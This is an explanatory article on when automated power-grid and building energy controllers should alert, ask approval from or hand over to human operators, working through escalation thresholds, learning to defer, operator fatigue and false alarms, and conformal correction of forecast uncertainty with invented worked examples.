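# When automated grid and energy controllers should hand decisions to human operators under unreliable forecasts

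## Who runs the grid and what a controller hands over

A power grid carries electricity from power plants, wind farms and solar panels over high-voltage lines to homes and businesses. In most regions a single organisation, the system operator, balances supply and demand from a control room, and software does much of this balancing. A controller is software or a device that adjusts equipment without waiting for a person at each step. It may set the output of power plants, charge a battery or turn down the heating in an office block. Many controllers act on forecasts of supply and demand that are sometimes badly wrong. Someone has to decide beforehand when the controller should stop acting on its own calculation and call a person, and that person must be able to help.

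### How a forecast error becomes a shortage

Wires store no energy, and batteries hold only a fraction of what customers use in a day, so generators must at every moment supply as much power as customers draw plus what the lines lose as heat. An imbalance first affects the frequency. Large generators are rotating machines that together hold the alternating current at 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe. When demand exceeds supply, the missing energy comes from the machines' rotation, so they slow down and the frequency drops. If it drops far enough, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which deepens the shortage. Automatic devices then disconnect some customers to keep the rest of the system running, which is called load shedding.

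Many plants cannot start at short notice, so operators make rough forecasts of weather and demand several days ahead to decide which plants to keep ready and which maintenance to postpone. Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, describe the later stages from the viewpoint of the French transmission operator RTE, where they work. Day-ahead planning gives the control room the likely trends and some actions to consider. During the day, staff use forecasts for the next few hours in five-minute steps.

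Reserve is generating capacity or reducible demand that the operator holds beyond the forecast need. It covers contingencies, which are sudden losses of a generator, line or other large element, and forecast error, which is the actual value minus the forecast value. A positive demand error means customers used more than expected. According to WXXI News' *Report says New York’s energy grid is at a risky 'inflection point'* (2026), New York's system operator reported that year that reserves had fallen by around 80% from a few years earlier because new plants had not made up for the old ones that closed. Demand can also exceed even a pessimistic estimate. Kroposki (2025), in *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations*, puts the typical winter peak in Texas at 57 gigawatts and the "extreme" one at 67, but the actual peak in the cold spell of February 2021 was 69.

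In an example with invented numbers, a city region expects demand to peak at 8,000 megawatts at 19:00 on a hot evening, and its operator has enough plants ready to meet that peak, plus 500 megawatts of reserve. At 16:30 demand is already 200 megawatts above forecast, and the gap is widening by 100 megawatts every half hour. If that continues, demand at 19:00 will be 700 megawatts above forecast, which is 200 more than the reserve can cover. An idle gas plant could cover the shortfall, but it needs two hours to start, so the operator has to give the order by 17:00 or choose among worse options later.

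The same error can also cause trouble where there is plenty of generation. Power divides among all the available lines according to their physical properties, not along a route that someone picks. If the extra demand is in the city centre and the spare plants are in the north, the northern lines carry more than planned. An overloaded line heats up and sags. Unless an operator relieves it, it eventually disconnects, and its power moves to neighbouring lines, which may then overload.

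### What runs by itself and what people decide

Much of grid control was automatic long before anyone proposed using AI for it. Protection relays detect a fault, such as a tree touching a line, and cut off the affected equipment in a fraction of a second. Frequency control works over seconds. Power plants raise their output as the frequency falls, and a central computer sends them further corrections. Typically every five minutes, market software in many regions recalculates the cheapest combination of plants that will meet the short-term forecast without overloading the lines. No one approves these steps individually, and the fastest happen too quickly for anyone to do so.

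Control-room staff handle the problems that have no standard answer. According to Marot and colleagues, they can reroute power by changing how lines connect, adjust generation, limit consumption by a few percent or use batteries. They mostly look for a remedy by hand, drawing on experience, and check it in a simulation before they act. Switching a line is quick, but starting a power plant can take a few hours, so operators have to make some decisions before the problem occurs. An operator who moves to a different network can need months of study to learn it.

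*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes much the same working day five years later, with few automated aids for choosing a remedy. Marot is an author of both papers, so the second is not fully independent confirmation of the first.

Machine learning, software that derives its rules from data, is now used at three points in grid operation, the first of which is forecasting. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas system operator, lists more accurate forecasts among the technology's main benefits. A forecast error affects everything downstream, including the old market software.

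Recommended actions are the second point of entry, and ERCOT expects them to help its staff decide faster at critical moments. But several operators act on the same interconnected grid. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, ran thousands of simulations in which they gradually increased the number of operators with AI. Performance eventually began to decline because the operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, which those without it struggled to understand and respond to. These operators were simulated, but the result suggests that good advice to one control room can lead to actions that another doesn't expect.

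The third is energy control on the customer's side, where the software usually acts without human approval. RAND studied AI that continuously adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings, and AI that shifts consumption to cheaper hours. In a model of one very cold week in Europe, the heating and cooling control more than doubled energy reserves and lowered average costs by around 10%. Shifting consumption hardly changed prices, but it improved reserves and smoothed demand. The researchers also warned that such systems could behave erratically in an emergency that their training data represented poorly. An extreme cold spell, when reserves are most valuable, could easily be such an emergency.

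In a British pilot in December 2025, AI software cut a data centre's energy use by more than a third in under a minute while protecting its most critical work. The strain on the grid was simulated, and the source, National Grid Partners' *2026 Utility Innovation Survey* (2026), is a press release from an investor in the company that led the pilot.

### Three ways of calling the operator

An automated controller escalates when it passes a decision, or a warning about one, to a human operator. It can do this through an alert, an approval request or a handover.

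In an alert, the controller warns the operator and keeps acting. In the city example, it reports at 16:30 that demand is 200 megawatts above forecast and that the gap is growing, while it continues to adjust plants and discharge batteries. In an approval request, the controller recommends starting the gas plant but does not start it until the operator agrees. In a handover, the controller stops and the operator takes over the whole task while demand is still climbing.

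An alert is quick to read and easy to ignore. The operator has to answer an approval request by a deadline, such as 17:00, because not answering has the same effect as refusing unless the designer has given the controller a default. A handover is the most demanding, since the operator first has to find out how full the batteries are, which plants are already at their limit and what the controller was about to do.

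Lead time is the time between an escalation and the last moment when action is useful. An approval request at 16:30 gives the operator 30 minutes to decide on the gas plant, while one at 16:55 gives five. The controller could have escalated at 16:00 and left an hour, but the gap was then only 100 megawatts, and on many evenings a gap of that size would close by itself. A designer settles this trade-off by setting an escalation threshold, the level of estimated risk or uncertainty above which the controller escalates. Choosing that level is a problem for decision theory.

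There are two reasons to escalate, so the estimate can be of two different things. One reason is that the forecast is uncertain. Suppose the heat is unlike anything in the forecasting model's training data, and the prediction interval for 19:00 (the range that should contain the actual value with a stated probability, such as 90%) runs from 8,100 to 9,000 megawatts. The reserve is enough for the bottom of that range but far too small for the top. An operator may be able to narrow the range if she knows, for instance, that a large steelworks is about to end its shift.

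The other reason is that the controller has no good action even if the forecast is right. Suppose the interval is narrow, from 8,650 to 8,750 megawatts, and the gas plant is out for repair. More information about demand would not help. The operator has authority and a wider set of options. She can ask large customers to cut back, or decide which districts will lose power first. She may also be able to get help from outside. New York's system operator, for example, can buy power from utilities in other states, according to WXXI News.

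Confusing these two reasons leads to bad thresholds. A controller that monitors only the width of the prediction interval will fail to alert the operator in the second case, when help is most needed. It will also alert the operator needlessly on a mild evening when the forecast is vague but the reserve is ample. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe an earlier design by Marot and others that comes closer to what is needed, in which the AI sends an alarm in advance when confidence in its own action is low. Either reason can lower that confidence, and the operator still needs to know which one did, because the useful response differs.

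### The person who gets the call

All this assumes that the operator can respond well. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation itself undermines this assumption, because it leaves people the hardest and least practised work. Designers automate what they can and leave operators to monitor the system for long periods and make rare but crucial interventions. Everyday work no longer exercises the skills those interventions require, so operators of automated systems need more training than their predecessors did. Marot and colleagues point out that power grids were one of her opening examples.

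Researchers have since named several ways this can go wrong. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less often than its real failure rate calls for, so that the operator misses failures or notices them late. Automation bias is following an automated recommendation despite available evidence against it, as when an operator approves the gas plant even though her own screen shows the line from it is full. The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and skill in operators who supervise automation and must then take over.

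Marot and colleagues worry that persuasive recommendations could slowly erode operators' deep knowledge of their own area, with catastrophic consequences when the system fails. They recommend regular training and manual problem-solving. Their warning is based on analogy with other fields, not on measurements of grid staff. If they are right, the threshold for handing over is harder to set, because operators will be least prepared to take over from a controller that rarely hands them decisions.

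### How far AI advises and how far it acts

The most detailed account from 2026 of AI in daily use at a system operator comes from a vendor. In *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro describes software that his company, OATI, built with the California Independent System Operator. The software reviews requests to take power plants and lines out of service. More than 700 new requests arrive every day across much of the western United States, and reviews used to begin with many hours of manual checking. Each night, the software now goes through more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes and flags anomalies for staff. Another component monitors critical outages and alerts staff when conditions change. Human reviewers still make the final decisions, so the software provides advice and alerts rather than acting autonomously.

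Khuhro gives figures for the software's speed but not for how often it misses something. When an audience asked about missed events, the panel recommended comparing the software with classical methods and described the humans in the loop as a second line of defence. Bainbridge's argument is a reason to doubt that they will be a strong one after a few uneventful years.

Other projects are at an earlier stage. EPRI (2026), the American power industry's research institute, has demonstrated an assistant that explains alarms in plain language and recently began suggesting basic actions. Its early online version covers a single substation. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is testing AI tools with Amazon that are meant to help operators during storms and attacks, and AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* quotes one of the laboratory's researchers on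 the aim of augmenting human oversight. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy is funding tools to support operators in real time. As the sources describe them, none of these tools switches a line or starts a power plant on its own.

AI acts more freely outside the control room, in the buildings and data centres described above. The division is not strict, though. RAND also reports that grid operators have started to use AI to isolate faults, but it does not say whether a person confirms each step.

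Two recent surveys measure whether energy companies use AI, but not what the AI may do without human approval. In a National Grid Partners survey, 78% of utility innovation leaders said they were using at least one AI application to manage demand for grid connections. POWER Magazine's *Empowering the Grid* cites an October 2025 survey in which 42% of more than 160 energy executives were still exploring AI or in the early stages of using it.

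Regulators are only now trying to find out how utilities use AI. In September 2026 New York ordered its utilities to report on their AI twice a year. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) lists inspections, outage modelling and customer service among the growing uses, none of which is real-time control. An expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had done and why. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that Connecticut's attorney general says the extent of utilities' AI use is not public. He has asked the state's utility regulator for an inquiry that would set out how much human oversight each system has.

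## The theory of when to hand over

In decision theory, whether to call the operator depends on the risk that the controller will fail if it keeps acting and the risk that the operator will fail if she takes over. Comparing these risks takes only a short formula, but estimating its inputs is much harder. Some complications, such as a tired operator or a forecast that will be better in half an hour, change the formula itself. The worked examples below use invented figures.

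### The basic rule

Let p be the probability that the controller's planned action fails, and L the cost of a failure, such as the harm from disconnecting a district on a hot evening. Carrying on automatically costs p × L on average. If the operator takes over, she fails with probability q, and the call itself has a cost c, mainly because it takes her away from other work. A handover therefore costs q × L + c on average. The controller should escalate when carrying on costs more:

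p × L > q × L + c

Dividing both sides by L gives the escalation threshold:

p > q + c/L

The threshold for handing over rises with the operator's error rate and the cost of her time, c, and falls as the loss from a failure, L, grows. For a regional blackout, L is so large that c/L is close to zero, and the decision depends almost entirely on whether the controller or the operator is more likely to fail.

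A similar rule appeared earlier in pattern recognition. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best policy for a system that may refuse to classify a case instead of guessing. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* restates this policy as refusing whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds the cost of refusing. Chow's model uses the same cost for every refusal, so that one number must cover everything that happens afterwards, including a person's mistakes, whereas the escalation rule splits it into q and c/L.

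Chow also showed that a designer can calculate the error rate from how the number of refusals changes with the threshold. For example, if 900 of 1,000 evenings carry a 1% risk of failure and the other 100 carry a 10% risk, a threshold of 3% sends the 100 riskier evenings to the operator and leaves the controller with nine expected failures. A threshold of 0.5% sends all 1,000 to the operator. If the probabilities are right, the designer can work this out before the controller has made any mistakes.

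*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) compares the expected value of giving a failure-detection task to a human or to automation. The comparison requires the miss rate and false-alarm rate of each, the prior probability of a failure, and the benefits of right decisions and losses from wrong ones. The two error rates are separate because a single probability of failure does not distinguish missing a problem from reacting to one that isn't there.

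Suppose a dangerous overload occurs in one of every 1,000 intervals. The automation misses 10% of overloads and reacts needlessly in 5% of normal intervals, while a human misses 30% but reacts needlessly in only 1%. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the human is the better choice despite missing three times as many overloads, because normal intervals are so much more common. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful, the automation is better. The two perform equally well when a miss is about 200 times as harmful.

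### A worked example with a wrong forecast

On another evening in the city region from the earlier example, the spare reserve is 800 megawatts. The operator's error rate q is 0.01 and c/L is 0.02, so the escalation threshold is 0.03.

A shortage occurs if demand exceeds the forecast by more than 800 megawatts. Assume forecast errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 400 megawatts. The reserve then covers errors of up to two standard deviations, and the probability of a larger error is 2.3%. This is below the threshold, so the controller carries on. In unsettled weather the standard deviation might be 600 megawatts. The same reserve now covers only 1.33 standard deviations, the probability of a shortage is 9.1%, and the controller escalates.

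Now suppose the standard deviation is 400 megawatts again, but the forecast is also 400 megawatts too low on average, perhaps because many households have bought air conditioners since engineers last trained the model. Half the reserve goes to covering this error. The remaining 400 megawatts cover only one standard deviation, so the true risk of a shortage is 15.9%. The controller still computes a risk of 2.3% and does not hand over the decision, because nothing in the rule lets it detect the error in the forecast.

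*Multiple Reject Thresholds* examined this weakness and showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposed a separate threshold for each class of case, which did better in tests on remote-sensing images. A grid controller could likewise have its own threshold for heat waves. In the example, the true risk reaches 3% when the controller's estimate is only about 0.2%, so the heat-wave threshold would have to be about 0.2%. But anyone who knew the error well enough to work this out could more simply correct the forecast, so separate thresholds are mainly useful where engineers can't change it, for instance because a vendor supplies it. The threshold can be no better than the statistical methods used to estimate the forecast's spread and bias.

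### Learning to defer

So far q has been one number, but an operator handles some situations well and others badly. Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that takes this into account. The software learns from past cases both how to decide and when to leave the decision to a human expert.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) sets out the standard version. A classifier gives an answer, and a rejector chooses between that answer and the expert's. Training penalises every wrong final answer equally, whether it came from the classifier or the expert, so the best rejector defers whenever the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right about the case at hand. This is the basic rule with a free call, except that p and q now depend on the situation, so an expert who is worse on average can still get the cases she is better at.

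Such a system needs many examples that include both the right answer and the expert's answer. A controller that learns on the job faces a further difficulty. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) analyses it for language models that can pass questions to human experts. The system in the paper receives feedback on its own answer only when it defers. A few lucky results early on can make it overconfident about one type of question, so it stops deferring on that type and never gets the evidence that would correct it. The paper's algorithm guards against this with a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the system's accuracy, which makes it defer more often while it has little evidence.

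They also tested a policy that takes a system's confidence at face value. Two small language models answered each question in a medical set 20 times. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the more accurate model was right only 79% of the time and the other 68%. The policy, which treated agreement as a true probability, had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as the best learning policy. It did fairly well on two sets of mathematics questions, where agreement was a better guide to accuracy. The hidden forecast error in the city example causes harm in the same way as the models' overconfidence on the medical questions.

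Power grids differ helpfully from this setting because everyone finds out when a controller causes a shortage, whether or not it called the operator. But shortages are rare, and no one can observe what the operator would have done on an evening that the controller handled alone, so most training cases would have to come from simulations and drills.

### When each call makes the next one costlier

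The basic rule applies to each call separately, but an operator who is dealing with one problem has less time for the next. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) studies how to assign tasks that arrive one at a time to people and AI models, each of which can take only a fixed share. It proves that the best policy puts a "shadow price" on each one's capacity. With one controller and one operator, a case goes to the operator when p − q exceeds a shadow price just high enough to keep her within her share. Some simulated grid competitions impose a similar limit through an attention budget, which caps how often the controller may call the operator.

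The operator's limited capacity also affects which cases the controller should hand over. Suppose she has time for only one of two cases. In the first, the controller would fail with probability 30% and she would fail with probability 28%. In the second, the figures are 10% and 1%. Handing over the second case lowers the chance of failure by nine percentage points, compared with two for the first. A controller that ranks cases only by its own risk of failure would hand over the first, where she helps less.

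Deferring a fixed share of decisions suits a steady flow of work, but decisions on a grid are more likely to come in bursts, because one heat wave causes trouble in several places. The model by Saketos and colleagues therefore includes a queue. The system should defer when the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the cost of a review plus the cost of the extra congestion, so the escalation threshold rises as the queue grows. In their main experiments, an error costs 1, a review costs 0.25 and each waiting question costs 0.03 per round, while the experts have a 35% chance of finishing a review in any round. Even with an empty queue, the expected wait adds nearly 0.06 to the cost of a review, so the system should never defer unless its risk of error is above about 31%.

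*Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* (2010) models an operator who decides more accurately if she takes longer, while other tasks lose value as they wait. The best policy is for her to drop some tasks. A grid operator can't simply ignore an approval request, so the controller would have to hold back less valuable requests and have a default action ready for each.

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, point out that the classical theory assumes each deferral carries a fixed penalty and gets an immediate answer, which is unrealistic when human reviewers have a backlog. Spending more on the automation can also save scarce human time. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) models a service in which a more expensive chatbot resolves more requests, so fewer reach the staff. The equivalent on a grid might be to run more simulations before each decision,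 or to buy more reserve.

Calls can also raise q. *Optimal Remote Estimation Over Use-Dependent Packet-Drop Channels* (2016) considers an operator who supervises several drones. Each request adds to the operator's workload and makes the operator more likely to ignore requests. The paper proves that a threshold policy is best when the operator is unlikely to ignore requests. When the operator is overloaded, the best policy may not be a threshold policy.

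Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, build fatigue into learning to defer. Their simulated expert improves briefly while warming up and then gets worse with every case. On one set of images, the expert's accuracy starts at 70–90%, peaks at 80–100% and falls to 40–50%. A policy that tracked the expert's workload was more accurate than methods that assumed constant performance, whatever share of the cases the expert took. But the policy was trained on fatigue curves of the same general shape as those in the tests. The result shows that tracking fatigue improves accuracy if people tire in this way, but it doesn't show that grid operators do.

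Too little work may also be a problem. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) assumes that operators respond most efficiently when they are busy for some optimal fraction of their time. If they are busy for more than a threshold fraction, the system suggests a rest just long enough to bring them back to the optimum. Zhang and colleagues also set a minimum workload for the expert, but they use it to control how work is divided between the person and the AI. If idle operators do perform worse, an occasional call that isn't strictly necessary could be worthwhile because it lowers q for the next one.

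### Waiting for a better forecast

A controller that waits longer to hand over usually has a better forecast, but it leaves the operator less time. Choosing when to hand over is an optimal-stopping problem. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* explains a famous version, which the statistician Abraham Wald solved. A decision-maker sees observations one at a time. After each, he can accept either of two hypotheses or take a fixed penalty to see another observation. He should continue while the evidence is ambiguous and stop once it favors one hypothesis strongly enough.

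On a grid, the penalty for waiting rises as the 17:00 deadline for starting the gas plant approaches. *CC-AOS* (2026) deals with stopping problems that have a deadline. At each step, the decision-maker compares the risk of deciding now with the penalty for making another observation plus the expected risk after it. The best time to stop depends on the current evidence, the time left and the penalty for observing again. A grid controller therefore needs a schedule of thresholds, with different values at 16:00 and 16:55.

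Suppose that at 16:00 the risk of a shortage is 9%. If the controller calls the operator then, the operator has an hour and q is 1%, so the expected cost is 3% of L, including 2% of L for the call. If the controller waits until 16:30, there is an 80% chance that the risk will have fallen to 1% and a 20% chance that it will have risen to 41%, which still averages 9%.

If the risk falls, the controller carries on with an expected loss of 1%. If it rises, the controller calls, but the operator now has half the time and fails in 5% of cases, which brings the expected loss to 7%. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 7%, or 2.2%. The controller should wait even though the risk is three times the basic threshold. The basic rule only compares calling now with never calling, so it makes the controller call too early when a later call is still possible. Waiting is no longer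 better if the shorter lead time raises the operator's error rate above 9%, so the decision depends heavily on how well she works under time pressure.

More lead time is not always useful. *Serve Now or Improve Later?* (2026) analyses a computer system that receives a warning of a surge in demand and can either free up capacity early or wait. Acting early is worthwhile when p × B exceeds (1 − p) × F, where p is the probability of a real surge, B is the benefit of acting early, and F is the loss from acting on a false alarm. This is the same as p exceeding F/(B + F), so if the benefit is nine times the loss, the threshold is 10%. A longer lead time lowers the threshold only to the extent that it increases B. For a grid operator, 90 minutes' notice is no better than 60 if she can do nothing useful with the extra half hour.

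The timing of a handover also depends on how the designer weighs accuracy against delay. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) studies early warnings that a conversation or an AI agent's task will fail. It proves that, under an ideal policy, giving more weight to accuracy relative to delay never makes the alert earlier and may make it later. A control room that penalises false calls may therefore hear about real problems later.

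### Why most alerts are false

Because failures are rare, even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose a controller checks for trouble every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and a failure is coming in one of every 1,000 intervals. The controller detects 90% of failures and gives a false alert in 5% of normal intervals. On average, it gives about 0.26 true alerts a day, or roughly one every four days, and about 14 false alerts a day, so fewer than 2% of its alerts are true.

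To make half of the alerts true at the same detection rate, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.09%. False alerts would probably cluster, because whatever triggers the detector at 16:30 is often still there at 16:35. The operator might have three or four bouts of alerts a day instead of 14 separate alerts. That would be less disruptive, but most of the bouts would still be false.

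Whether these alerts are worth sending depends on the form of escalation. After the detector triggers, the probability of failure is about 1.8%. That is below the 3% threshold of the worked example, so it doesn't justify a handover. An alert requires a different calculation because the controller keeps acting, and the operator needs to step in only if something is wrong. Let m be the probability that she fails to rescue a situation in which the controller is about to fail. The alert then prevents a failure with probability p × (1 − m), and is worth sending when

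p > (c/L) / (1 − m)

If an alert costs a tenth as much as a handover, c/L is 0.002. With m at 0.5, the threshold is 0.4%, and the detector's alerts are well worth sending. But m is unlikely to stay at 0.5 after weeks of false alerts. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* (2007), data tend to support the "cry-wolf" effect, in which people comply less with alerts as false alarms increase. If m rises to 0.9, the threshold becomes 2% and the same alerts are no longer worth sending. The formula also leaves out the harm an operator can do by intervening needlessly, which would raise the threshold further.

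Designers should tune a detector for the operator who will work with it. *Systems with Human Monitors* models an automated alarm and a person who watch partly overlapping, noisy information. Designers usually choose the setting that gives the alarm alone the best balance of detections and false alarms. The analysis shows that this setting does not give the best combined performance, because combined performance depends strongly on how the person monitors. The same software may therefore need a different threshold in a control room with one busy operator than in a room with three.

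### Whether the operator really is the better choice

The basic rule requires a value for q, and evidence about rare emergencies is scarce. Even if an operator has handled 30 realistic drills without a mistake, that record is statistically compatible with a failure rate q of almost 10%. The threshold in the worked example could then lie anywhere from 2% to nearly 12%, so it is unclear whether the evening with a 9.1% risk justifies a call. It takes about 300 faultless drills to show with the same confidence that q is below 1%.

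q can be broken down further. MITRE's *Lessons Lost*, a review of research on failure detection, describes a 1976 analysis by Curry and Gai that divides the response to a failure into detecting it, identifying it and correcting it. People can go wrong at each step if they misunderstand the system or have poor information. If each step succeeds 97% of the time, the whole response fails in almost 9% of cases. An alert helps with detection but may leave the operator to work out the cause alone. Curry and Gai also thought that stress from a high workload, combined with poor information, was especially harmful when a failure develops continuously. A slowly growing forecast error is a failure of that kind.

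The value of q also changes over time. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they recognised as healthy, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Their method takes the expert's recent record into account when deciding whether to defer, which improved accuracy in their simulations. This requires a steady supply of checked decisions. A radiologist produces those every day, but an operator whom the controller calls twice a month has hardly any recent record.

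A deeper problem is that q has to describe the operator's performance in the situations where the controller struggles, rather than her average performance. If she fails in 1% of ordinary cases but 10% of cases during record heat, the threshold on such a day is 12%, and calling her at a risk of 9.1% worsens the expected outcome. The irony Bainbridge described is a reason to expect such a gap between ordinary and extreme conditions.

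The operator and the controller can also fail for the same reason. If both rely on the forecast that is 400 megawatts too low, she is no more likely than the controller to detect the problem, so calling her would achieve little. She can add something if she looks out of the window or talks to a neighbouring operator. Wu and colleagues show that the benefit of choosing between agents case by case comes from differences in their relative strengths. In one of their examples, a language model with an average accuracy of 32% was better at college chemistry than one with an average accuracy of 47%. An engineer who sets a trigger for escalation should be able to say what information or authority the operator has in that situation that the controller lacks.

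### A safe fallback as a third option

A controller may also be able to switch automatically to a more cautious action, rather than carry on as planned or call an operator. A building controller can return to a fixed heating schedule. A grid controller can stop exporting power, keep its batteries full or buy extra reserve. If this fallback fails with probability s and costs k, the best choice is the option with the lowest value: p for carrying on, q + c/L for handing over, or s + k/L for the fallback.

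Suppose the controller in the worked example can buy another 400 megawatts of reserve without asking anyone, at a cost of 0.5% of L. On the evening with a standard deviation of 600 megawatts, the extra reserve reduces the risk of a shortage from 9.1% to 2.3%. The expected cost, including the purchase, is then 2.8% of L, slightly less than the 3% for calling the operator.

The fallback is even more useful on the evening with the hidden forecast error. The controller wrongly estimates its risk at 2.3%, which is too low to justify a call. That is still high enough to justify buying the extra reserve, which the controller calculates would cut the risk to about 0.6%. The purchase cuts the true risk from 15.9% to 2.3%, even though the controller never detects the forecast error. A cheap fallback is justified at a lower estimated risk than a call, so it leaves more room for error in the estimate.

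A fallback has to be safe in the conditions that trigger it, which is harder to arrange for power lines than for heating. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested a "safety shield" that simulates each proposed action before it takes effect and substitutes a conservative one if the action would overload a line. On a small simulated grid in normal conditions, a learned controller kept the system running for an average of 164 out of 200 time steps without the shield and 188 with it. When the shield screened random actions instead, the system ran for only 102 steps, so blocking dangerous actions did not make up for poor decisions.

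After a forced line outage, the unshielded controller failed within 50 steps on average, while one that combined the shield with longer-term planning lasted the full period. These averages come from only 20 to 30 runs. No human operator took part, so the experiment can't show whether calling one would have worked better. The shield also checks only a short way ahead, so it can allow an action that is safe for the next few minutes but uses up battery charge the grid will need at 19:00.

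A controller can switch to a cautious fallback and alert the operator at the same time. If the fallback holds the situation steady for 20 minutes, the operator gains that much lead time and is less likely to make a mistake. This works only if the fallback doesn't rule out her better options, for example by emptying the batteries before she has read the alert.

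## Statistical studies of forecast uncertainty

The handover rule compares the probability of failure with an escalation threshold, so the controller needs a good estimate of that probability. In the city example, a hidden forecast error made the estimate far too low. Statisticians judge such estimates mainly by coverage, the share of actual values that fall inside the prediction intervals. A forecast is calibrated if its actual coverage matches its stated coverage, so about 90% of actual values fall inside its 90% intervals. Many energy forecasts have much lower coverage than they state. Engineers can usually correct the average coverage, but the correction is least reliable in unusual conditions, when a controller most needs it.

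### Where an estimate of uncertainty comes from

Quantile regression trains a model to predict a percentile instead of the most likely value. For the 95th percentile of demand, the training penalty is 0.95 for each megawatt that actual demand is above the model's prediction and 0.05 for each megawatt that it is below. Raising the prediction by one megawatt therefore reduces the penalty by 0.95 on evenings when demand is higher and increases it by 0.05 on all the others. These changes balance when demand is higher than the prediction on exactly 5% of evenings, which is the definition of the 95th percentile. A second model, trained for the 5th percentile, gives the lower end of a 90% interval.

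Quantile regression doesn't assume that forecast errors follow a bell curve, and its intervals can be wide on unsettled days and narrow on calm ones. But the percentiles it predicts can be wrong. Somers (2026), in *The Cost of Coverage*, compared six forecasting methods at two British wind farms. At Kelmarsh, a six-turbine farm in the East Midlands, the 90% intervals from quantile regression covered 88% of outcomes half an hour ahead and only 83% a day ahead.

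Another approach is to run several models and treat the differences between their forecasts as a measure of uncertainty. A version that needs less computation runs one neural network many times, switching off a random part of it each time. In *Calibrated uncertainty quantification for prosumer flexibility aggregation in ancillary service markets*, Kumar, Pourmousavi and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulated data for 100 Danish homes with solar panels and batteries. The network predicted how much power the homes could offer the grid in each hour of the next day. The researchers ran it 1,000 times for each day and set intervals intended to contain all 24 hourly values on at least 80% of days. The intervals did so on practically none of the 10,000 test days. Versions of a model trained on the same data can produce similar forecasts that are all wrong, so similarity is weak evidence that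 a forecast is safe.

A controller can also check whether today's inputs resemble the training data. If the hottest day in the training data reached 38 degrees and today's forecast is 41, the model is extrapolating. Unusual combinations matter too, such as a typical July temperature in October. A simple detector measures the distance between today's inputs and the most similar past days, and raises an alarm when even the nearest are far away. An alarm doesn't mean the forecast is wrong, since a model may extrapolate well. The detector also misses any change that doesn't appear in the inputs, such as the new air conditioners in the city example.

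### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction corrects an interval using the forecast's past errors. It works with any forecasting model, including one that a vendor supplies and the operator can't retrain. Suppose the city's model gives an 80% interval for demand at 19:00, and engineers have kept ten past evenings out of the training data.

They begin by scoring each of these evenings. The score is the number of megawatts by which actual demand fell outside the interval. If demand was inside, the score is negative and gives the distance to the nearer end. In order from smallest to largest, the ten scores are:

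−260, −210, −150, −90, −40, −10, 30, 70, 120, 250

Six scores are negative, so the 80% intervals covered only six evenings out of ten. To find which score to use, the engineers add one to the number of evenings, multiply by the desired coverage (11 × 0.8 = 8.8), and round up to 9. The ninth-lowest score is 120, so they widen tonight's interval by 120 megawatts at each end, from 7,800–8,200 to 7,680–8,320.

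The extra one in the formula counts tonight. If tonight is like the other ten evenings, its score is equally likely to take any of the 11 places in the ranking. The chance that it is no larger than the ninth-smallest of the ten past scores is 9 in 11, or 82%, which is just enough. Using the eighth-smallest would lower the chance to 8 in 11, or 73%. If the original intervals had been too wide, the required score would have been negative and the same procedure would have narrowed them.

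Higher coverage needs more data. For 90% coverage, the engineers would need the tenth score, 250 megawatts. For 97%, which matches the 3% escalation threshold in the earlier example, they would need at least 33 past evenings, because with fewer the required rank would exceed the number of scores.

The calculation allows any distribution of errors, but it assumes that tonight is comparable with the past evenings, so that the order of the evenings wouldn't matter, a property statisticians call exchangeability. Seasons, weather and growth in demand routinely violate this assumption in energy data, so the guarantee doesn't strictly hold and researchers have to measure coverage on real data.

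### What the correction achieved for solar and wind

Moradi, Tanneau and colleagues (2025) measured the uncertainty of day-ahead solar forecasts from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory in *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction*. Their data cover 2019 and include 226 solar sites in ERCOT, the Texas grid. They used the first two months for the initial correction, then updated it daily using all the data available by then.

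Before correction, the 90% intervals for single Texas sites covered only 47.9% of outcomes in daylight hours. A plain conformal correction, much like the one above, raised coverage to 90.1% but widened the average interval from 21% of a site's capacity to 48%. For a 100-megawatt solar farm, the corrected interval spans 48 megawatts on average. It reflects the uncertainty more accurately, but an operator may not find it very informative.

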